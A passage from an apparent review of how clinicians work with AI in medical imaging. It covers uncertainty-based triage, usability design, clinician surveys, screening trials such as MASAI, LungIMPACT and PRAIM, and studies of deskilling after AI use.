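Verboom and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of examinations. Combined with the radiologists' original decisions on the rest, its decisions would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, at almost the same recall rate. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that letting the AI decide every examination would have found a similar number of cancers but more than doubled recalls. Using the cancer probability without the uncertainty measure would have left radiologists with 91% of the examinations.

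The AI would have classified one cancer found by screening as normal with high confidence. The cancer was a ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman. The first of her two radiologists had also read the breast as normal, but the second had not, and an arbitrator recalled her. Under selective referral, neither radiologist would have seen the images. The AI would also have made 19% of recall decisions without a radiologist, although Verboom suggests that radiologists could review those cases too.

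Referring cases the AI is unsure about to humans works less well if humans struggle with the same cases. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations the AI was unsure about. The test used the radiologists' past decisions, so it can't show how they would read a list of only referred cases.

High accuracy in the cases an AI handles without a clinician can also hide missed disease. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on images of the digestive tract was 68.3% overall and 85.2% for the quarter of images the model was most certain about. But sensitivity in that quarter was only 61.1%, so the model missed almost four in ten abnormalities in images that no clinician would have checked.

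Stated confidence worked much worse than Verboom's uncertainty measure. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found no confidence threshold that would keep any of the eight models' error rates at or below 5% on images from brain tumour patients. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the images, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. Testing only healthy people would have been misleading, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly cleared 83.7% of the healthy volunteers' images but found only 4.2% of the patients' lesions.

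Another approach is to train a separate model, called a router, to decide who should read each case. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, did this with recorded radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. A router that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. When the router could also choose a radiologist with AI advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

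This router probably didn't detect individual AI errors. It did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart, so it could have assigned each finding to either the AI or the radiologists, depending on which was usually better at it. A hospital could write that rule without training a router. Sun and colleagues also combined the radiologists' readings into one artificial expert, and no radiologist worked with the router. If the router sent one finding to a radiologist and left the others on the same X-ray to the AI, the radiologist would still have to open the image, so the share of time saved would be smaller than the share of decisions left to the AI.

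### Time, alarms and lasting effects

In the prostate experiment, radiologists took longer when they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. They took a median of 123 seconds per scan on their own and 145 seconds in total when they then reviewed the AI's answer, compared with 116 seconds when they saw it from the start. For a radiologist who reads 30 such scans a day, diagnosing first would add nearly 15 minutes. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) also says that delaying AI findings reduces the efficiency that hospitals want from the software. The extra time would be worthwhile if radiologists caught more errors, but the prostate experiment found no clear evidence that they did.

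Warnings are less burdensome until they become routine. Verboom's system classed 62% of mammograms as uncertain, which is useful for dividing the work. If software instead labelled them all "uncertain", radiologists would see the label on most of their list. They might soon stop noticing it, because cancer was no more common in those examinations (8.6 per 1,000) than in the ones the AI was certain about (9.8 per 1,000). The traffic light could have a similar problem, because it turns green only when three models all output complete confidence.

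*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes showing advice only when the model is confident, since clinicians have to verify every suggestion. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also hide correct suggestions made with low confidence. Clinicians would also need to know whether a blank screen means that the AI found nothing or that its confidence was too low.

Another option is to have the AI's alerts bypass the first readers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the alerts went to a panel of two or three senior readers, who also saw the AI's marks. This moves the extra work to senior staff, who might also tire of false alarms.

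None of these experiments tested whether a countermeasure kept working. The nudge trial used one session of about 75 minutes, and clinicians used the critique assistant for an hour. The prostate experiment had two rounds at least a month apart, but the second introduced a new workflow instead of repeating the first. Physicians might learn to ignore a traffic light after enough false warnings, or learn to use it better if they found out which warnings were right. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends using confidence measures to protect young pathologists from over-reliance, but notes that it would take a dedicated long-term study to find out how these measures affect their training.

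## Interviews, surveys and usability studies of what clinicians need

Researchers devised most of the warnings and workflows above and then tried them on clinicians. In human-centred design, designers first find out how clinicians work and what gets in their way, then decide what to build.

### Human-centred design as a procedure

The procedure has six steps, which designers repeat until the tool works well enough. Recent projects illustrate each one:

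1. Observe the work. Zając, Andersen and colleagues, in *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, studied radiology at nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya to learn what problems staff face.
2. Interview users. *VLM Use Cases for Radiology Imaging CHI 2024* (2024) describes how researchers set out to learn whether radiologists would want to work from an AI draft at all.
3. Build a prototype. Some of its output can be fake. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, had two expert radiologists describe lung nodules by hand, and let participants believe that the AI had written the descriptions.
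4. Test it on realistic tasks. The same researchers used real CT scans and a viewer that scrolled, zoomed and measured like the usual one, in a quiet hospital room with adjustable lights.
5. Log what people do, including their errors. The software in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* recorded how often radiologists accepted, changed or rejected its suggestions.
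6. Revise and test again. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, describe an assistant that predicts risk from health records. In early interviews, clinicians rejected a bare risk score because it left out how the disease had developed. The developers switched to a model that could show the risk changing from visit to visit.

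The errors in step 5 are often mistakes in reading the screen. In the lung nodule prototype, a small bar chart beside a number showed low, medium or high confidence. For a nodule that the AI called malignant, "high" meant a 38% chance of malignancy. A radiologist who looked only at the bars could easily have thought the AI was almost certain.

### What the usability standards require

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices, formalizes much of this procedure. The manufacturer first describes who will use the device, on which patients and where. It then lists foreseeable use errors, which are actions or omissions by the user that lead to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. It identifies which errors could cause harm, tests early designs to find problems (formative evaluation), and tests the final interface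 to check that people can use it safely (summative evaluation).

The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, concentrates on critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. It recommends that the final usability test include at least 15 representative users from each distinct group, so a product for radiologists and emergency doctors might need 30. Participants should get the same training as real users and no help during the test. Afterwards, the testers should ask them about each error to find its cause.

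A test of this size finds common problems but can miss rare ones. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that it appears at least once among n people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A study with 15 people has a 79% chance of including at least one who has a problem that affects one user in ten, and a 14% chance if the problem affects one in a hundred.

Many academic tests are much smaller. The CT experiment in *NV-Reason-CT* had two radiologists and ten scans. A test with two users has a 19% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten. The radiologists also read each scan without AI and then, after a short distraction, read it again with AI, so remembering the first reading could have inflated their impression of how much time the AI saved.

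Usability tests can also miss over-reliance. A doctor who accepts the AI's wrong "no fracture" result and sends home a patient with a broken wrist has used the interface as the designers intended. The test would reveal this danger only if the manufacturer included wrong advice and made catching it a critical task.

### Early lessons from pathology and eye clinics

In a 2019 study called *"Hello AI"*, Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the software's general strengths and limitations and what its developers had designed it to do best. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) reports that medical experts wanted an AI's capabilities described in well-defined metrics.

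According to Zhu and colleagues, Cai also found that clinicians need to understand the AI's "medical personality". Grading a cancer from a tissue sample depends partly on judgement, and a pathologist who knows that a colleague grades strictly can allow for it. Without similar knowledge of the software, a pathologist can't tell whether a disagreement is an error or a difference in strictness.

Ewals and colleagues later tested this kind of introduction on 20 Dutch radiologists. Their tutorial used three scans to show an obvious cancer, false alarms and missed nodules. It significantly improved the radiologists' understanding of the system, with or without a quiz. The quiz didn't significantly change how often they revised their assessments after seeing the AI's advice. Everyone had a tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether a tutorial improves reliance.

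In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to look for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They used to send the photographs to an eye specialist, who typically took one to two weeks to reply about those that looked normal. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google AI system that gave results on the spot. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The nurses hoped to use the system as proof when doctors dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. The nurses also hoped to learn from the system.

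The developers had designed the system to reject poor photographs, which protected its accuracy. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2020 that nurses often worked in poor light and that the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also had to upload every image, and one nurse said that a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

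*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme. A programme could achieve that accuracy and still cause long queues and unnecessary journeys, which an accuracy study alone would not reveal.

### What radiologists ask for now

In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues followed a hospital in Brisbane for more than two years as it introduced software that flags findings on chest CT scans. They drew on 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers before, during and after the rollout. They counted 56 barriers and 18 enablers (things that helped) before the rollout, and 82 barriers and 33 enablers afterwards.

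The number of barriers rose, but the last phase had more interviews and the number of enablers rose faster, so the rise doesn't prove that the software became harder to use. The change in the type of barrier is more informative. Most were organisational early on, but once people were using the software, they complained more about its accuracy, its connection to other systems and the amount of information it produced. Four radiologists had tried the software in 2021 and reported good experiences, but this small trial had evidently not prepared the department for these problems.

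Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 of the 23 radiologists they invited at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. All 18 said speed affected whether they would use AI, and 17 named accuracy or reliability. One radiologist would probably not use even a very accurate tool if checking its results and adding them to the report took eight minutes. Half wanted transparency, but most were content with a basic working knowledge, like their understanding of an MRI scanner.

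Fifteen of the 18 participants wanted humans to keep oversight. Chupetlovska and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the wish to save time, because a heavy workload makes AI attractive but also makes careful checking less likely. Seven radiologists worried about automation bias, mostly as a future problem, but the mammography experiments show that it already affects experienced readers.

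Eight of the radiologists thought an ideal tool would use information about the whole patient, including age, family history, earlier scans and laboratory tests. *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI*, by Schilder, Keyser and colleagues, describes a Dutch workshop where 17 people, including radiologists, developers and patient representatives, imagined future uses of AI in imaging. One scenario similarly combined several kinds of patient data, and participants discussed the trade-off between giving AI more information and protecting privacy.

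Giving a tool more inputs could also make its advice worse. In the tests by Restrepo and colleagues, when the text contradicted the X-ray, leading models followed the text and made little use of the image. A tool that reads the whole record would give these radiologists what they asked for, but it would need testing on records that are wrong or out of date.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that clinicians generally prefer tools for specific tasks, such as measuring or finding earlier scans, to an open-ended chatbot. It also describes an idea from the study in Denmark and Kenya for software that would compare the radiologist's report with the AI's findings and alert the radiologist only if they differ. This would keep the radiologist's first reading independent and take no extra time when the two agree, but frequent false alerts would soon make it a nuisance.

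### Surveys of use and trust

Surveys reach more people than interviews do, but those who answer may not be typical. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 1,692 US physicians in January and February. More than 80% used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Most of this use was for documentation and summaries, so the figure is weak evidence about diagnosis.

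HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* describes a survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries by Everlight Radiology, a company that reads scans remotely. It found that 57% did not use AI routinely, although 61% of those in the UK did. The UK figure is compatible with the Royal College of Radiologists' finding that three-quarters of UK departments use AI, because a department may have a tool that only some of its radiologists use.

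A 2024 European survey cited in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* found that 47.2% of respondents expected AI to increase their reporting workload. Only 572 of the 28,000 people contacted (about 2%) completed the survey, so its results could be heavily biased. For example, if 30% of radiologists used AI and were twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about it, users would make up 46% of respondents.

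Surveys are more useful for finding out what bothers people. In *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), breast radiologists named cost (71.5%), lack of trust (63.3%) and software integration (62.0%) as barriers. These percentages come from about 158 answers. *Referring physicians prioritise transparent AI in radiology* reports that the worries of doctors who request scans included opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility. Of the 453 physicians invited, 169 (37%) answered the main questions.

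The most revealing survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026), covered 65 radiologists who had access to one FDA-cleared product for detecting bleeding in the head. The paper doesn't report a response rate.

| Statement | Agreed |
| --- | --- |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
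| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
| I look less carefully after a negative AI result | 6.2% |

A detector can correct a radiologist's diagnosis only when it disagrees with them, but that is when these radiologists don't trust it. Some may still look again after an unexpected alert, since 35.4% said the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. But the AI's output sometimes arrived only after they had dictated the report.

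The share of respondents who admitted looking less carefully, 6.2%, is probably an underestimate. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that respondents may give the professionally acceptable answer, and that the survey didn't measure behaviour. Radiologists may also not notice that they are searching less.

### Why a preferred design may not be safe

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 people what they wanted and also tested what they did. Most were physicians, but 15% were medical students and only 12% worked in radiology. Among all participants, 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis.

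Participants rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, as well as having no explanation. They rated a box around the finding with a written report highest for clarity, completeness, speed and practical use. This format scored 4.18 out of 5 for clarity, while a heatmap alone scored 2.73. Participants also saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each format. Across the formats, half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. Even with the box and report, 32% of participants' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

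These percentages show that people can still make many mistakes with a format that gets the highest score on every rating. A clarity rating measures how easy an explanation is to understand, and a wrong explanation can be as easy to understand as a right one. The percentages don't show how often radiologists would make such errors, because few participants were radiologists, half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, and nobody reported how well the participants would have done alone.

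Clinicians can also misjudge whether a tool saves them time. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, the software suggested the next phrase in grey as the radiologist typed. All three radiologists gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for making writing faster. One of them had taken longer to write on average when using it, though the difference may have been due to chance. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. The 16 clinicians who tested the health-record assistant felt more confident with it, but Zhu and colleagues found that their accuracy hardly changed.

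Stated preferences are still good evidence about whether clinicians will tolerate a tool. They also reveal problems that controlled experiments leave out, such as results that arrive late. But designers have to measure whether a design protects patients from wrong advice, as in the experiments on explanations and confidence displays.

### Design requirements

The findings above support six requirements for an assistant that works with images and other data:

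| Requirement | What the software should provide | Finding behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known limits before first use | Accuracy for each finding, examples of typical errors, and the population in the training data | Cai's pathologists asked about strengths and limitations; nine of the 18 radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues wanted to know the training population |
| Inputs used and missing | A list of the images, notes and results behind the answer, with their dates | Radiologists want AI to use the whole record, but a finished draft doesn't reveal which parts the model received |
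| Evidence for each finding | A marked region, or a link to the note or result | Participants in the test by Wagner and Schlippe preferred a box with a report; radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues wanted more precise locations |
| Easy correction | Rejecting or editing a suggestion takes no more effort than accepting it | The three radiologists who tested the typing assistant rejected between 32% and 59% of its suggestions |
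| Fit with the workstation | Results inside the usual image viewer before the radiologist starts the report | Twelve of the 18 interviewed radiologists stressed integration; late results reduced the bleeding detector's usefulness |
| A plan for unreadable images | A reason for the rejection, and a quick route to a human reader | Rejected photographs sent Thai patients to another clinic on another day |

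*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes a design that would meet several of these needs. Each piece of a draft report would show whether it came from a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model or a finding that the radiologist had confirmed. The software would flag unsupported claims, and the radiologist could edit everything before signing. The paper reports no results from users.

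The requirements can conflict. Labels and links for every sentence would make a draft easier to check but could add to the information overload that staff in Brisbane complained about. A sensible compromise might be to always flag missing inputs and unsupported claims, and to show the other labels and links only when the radiologist selects a sentence.

Designers can also turn each requirement into a usability test task. To test the second requirement, they could remove the earlier X-ray from a case, leave "unchanged since last week" in the draft, and count how many radiologists notice that the model had no earlier image to compare.

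## Patient trials and studies of routine use

Usability tests can show whether clinicians will tolerate a tool, but a comparison in real care is needed to show whether patients do better with it. In breast screening, the main such comparison is Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

### MASAI: a whole screening workflow

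In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Only a score of 10 counted as high risk. Radiologists saw the score for every examination, plus marks on suspicious areas if the score was 8 or more.

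*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, 100 examinations need about 110 readings instead of 200, a drop of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the actual reduction as 44%, so it came from dropping most second readings, not from faster reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
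| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some were visible on the mammogram but readers missed them, while others grew later. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers because a workflow that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

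MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether AI-supported reading was worse than standard reading by more than a fixed margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Non-inferiority depends on the upper limit of that range. AI-supported reading might plausibly lead to as many as 18% more interval cancers, or about one more for every 3,200 women, which is just inside the margin.

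The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the result. Gommers and colleagues report the lower number of invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) only descriptively, and it calls for the same caution.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is better, since that difference was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is

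cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Most of the gain came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, because interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The other extra cancers might have turned up at a later screening, when they could have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

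MASAI also can't show how individual radiologists relied on the AI. Suppose that in one hospital the marks help radiologists find 20 extra cancers, but low scores lead them to overlook four that they would otherwise have caught. In another, the marks help them find 16 extra cancers and the low scores cause no misses. Both hospitals would report 16 extra cancers. That total is enough for a screening programme deciding whether to adopt the workflow, but it wouldn't show that radiologists in the first hospital relied too heavily on the low scores.

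The result also does not apply to every way of using AI in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the pooled average, because the studies had different research questions. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 without significantly changing recalls.

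### LungIMPACT: faster reports without faster diagnosis

A quicker or better reading helps patients only if the hospital can act on it. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested this at five NHS trusts in England with 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026). Reporting staff could see the AI's marks on every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, the software also flagged suspected abnormal X-rays on the worklist so staff could report them first. The trial therefore compared AI with and without prioritization, and had no group without AI.

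| Median time from X-ray to | With sorting | Without sorting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Sorting saved about 13 hours on a path to diagnosis that typically took 46 days. (The median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes every later CT scan, many of them unrelated to the X-ray. For scans within 14 days, the median was 8 days in both groups.)

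In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Woznitza said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." An earlier trial by members of the same team supports this view. When radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for same-day CT, median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, although the trial included only 49 cancers. In LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT on the same day as their X-ray.

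The AI and the final report disagreed about at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays (30.3%), and experts reviewed 26,505 of these. Woznitza and colleagues say the review identified 6,750 cases with findings that needed action. However, their breakdown adds up to 4,994 (19% of the reviewed cases), and the difference of 1,756 equals the number of disagreements that experts did not review. More than half of the 4,994 were incidental findings for a GP to follow up, but 672 were suspected lung cancers.

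Many of the disagreements were false alarms. Among the reviewed X-rays, experts rejected 5,783 of the AI's nodule findings and confirmed 1,306. These counts don't measure the AI's overall accuracy, because the review left out X-rays on which the AI and the report fully agreed. Reporting staff said they dismissed most false alarms quickly.

Some of the rejected advice may have been important. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the AI classified the X-ray as abnormal but staff reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found the X-ray abnormal. Relying too little on the AI may have delayed these diagnoses, but the AI may have flagged something other than the cancer, such as an enlarged heart, and the researchers knew of only a few definite mistakes by the reporting staff. In another 22 patients, staff reported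 the X-ray as abnormal but the AI classified it as normal, so relying on the AI could have delayed those diagnoses.

### PRAIM: when radiologists choose whether to use AI

Routine use gives clinicians more freedom than a trial does, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose for each case whether to use an ordinary image viewer or one with AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

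The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be unsuspicious, the software's safety net showed an alert and marked the area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. The software gave no advice on all other examinations.

During the study, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest. They did this partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. The switching left more of the likely cancers in the group without AI. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable examinations, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

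| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The study's main result, a 17.6% higher detection rate without more recalls, therefore depends heavily on the correction. The researchers checked the method with a sham intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

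More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists can use this kind of AI on a national scale, but MASAI, which was randomized, is better evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancer.

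A smaller US study found no clear benefit. Allegretto describes it in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. At Johns Hopkins, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women before the hospital introduced AI and 7.0 afterwards, and the recall rate rose from 12.3% to 12.8%. Neither change was statistically significant. The study included only about 145 cancers before and 171 after, so it could easily have missed a 20% improvement.

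The benefit of AI may depend on who reads the images. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective US study in which general radiologists using AI found cancer at a similar rate to breast specialists.

### Override rates and reading times

PRAIM provides a rare record of how radiologists respond to AI alerts in daily work. Its safety net showed an alert in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts and overrode the other 1,156 (52%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist reading the same examination might have caught some of them.

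An override rate of 52% could reflect good judgement or under-reliance. If few of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, the radiologists spared many of them unnecessary tests. If the rejected alerts were right as often as the accepted ones (19%), the radiologists dismissed about 220 cancers. The true number is probably much lower, since the radiologists had a reason to reject these alerts, but finding out will take two or three years of follow-up.

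Reading times suggest that the "normal" tag also affected behaviour. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. They may have trusted the tag, or the tagged mammograms may have been easier to read. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because they could not measure reading times in the ordinary viewer. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, so they did not always follow the tag.

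### Why incident reports undercount errors

Hospitals and manufacturers also learn about errors from incident reports. In the US, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA warns that these reports can't establish how often a problem occurs, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how many times clinicians used the device.

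Over-reliance on AI is especially likely to go unreported. When a radiologist misses a cancer after a negative AI result, the record looks like an ordinary reading error. The cancer may be found a year later at another hospital, where nobody can see what the software showed. For example, if false reassurance from AI contributed to 100 missed cancers, doctors might later recognise 60 as visible on the original image, check the AI's output for 20 of those, and file reports on only five.

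Under-reliance is even less likely to appear in incident reports, because the software has not malfunctioned when a clinician rejects correct advice. For example, LungIMPACT found the 53 lung cancers with an abnormal AI result and a normal X-ray report by comparing the AI's output with the report for every X-ray and then tracing later diagnoses. Incident reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but a low number of them is poor evidence that a tool is safe.

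### Detection after AI is switched off

Clinicians might become worse at working without AI, even if it helps them while it is on. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI marks possible growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

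Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI made the endoscopists less motivated and less focused when working without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was marking growths. But their study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors may have been busier or seen patients who were less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but in more than a third of cases they did not know why the patient had the colonoscopy.

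The results with AI on also raise doubts. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI makes endoscopists worse without it. If so, a randomised trial that compares days with AI to days without it would exaggerate the benefit. With these rates, AI would seem to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though detection was 28.4% before AI arrived.

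In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one task less may redirect their attention to others, such as viewing more of the bowel wall. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice without AI. Replying to the letters, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, which fairly describes its strength.

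A later Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
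| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The results may differ because the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI before the final phase, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that a loss of skill could be temporary. The confidence interval for their experienced group excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate in the odds of a finding, but a smaller drop remains possible. The inexperienced group's first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

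Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which clinicians' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. However, the clinicians may have improved through ordinary learning over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* tested how three senior radiologists read chest CT scans after they stopped using AI, and the results were mixed. Before their hospital introduced AI, the radiologists had reported lung nodules in 37.8% of 980 scans. After 26 months of using AI, they reread the same scans without it and reported nodules in 26.5%. After three months without AI, they reported nodules in 43.2%.

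Using the same scans avoids the Polish study's problem with changing patients. But nobody established which nodules were real, and most of the difference involved nodules of 5 mm or less. Radiologists who reported fewer of these may have missed them or decided they weren't worth mentioning. The rise above the original level also suggests that something besides skill changed. By the third reading, the radiologists may have been searching harder because they knew the study was about nodules. The result gives hospitals a reason to be careful when AI suddenly becomes unavailable, but it is weak evidence of lasting harm.

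### Trainees who learn with AI

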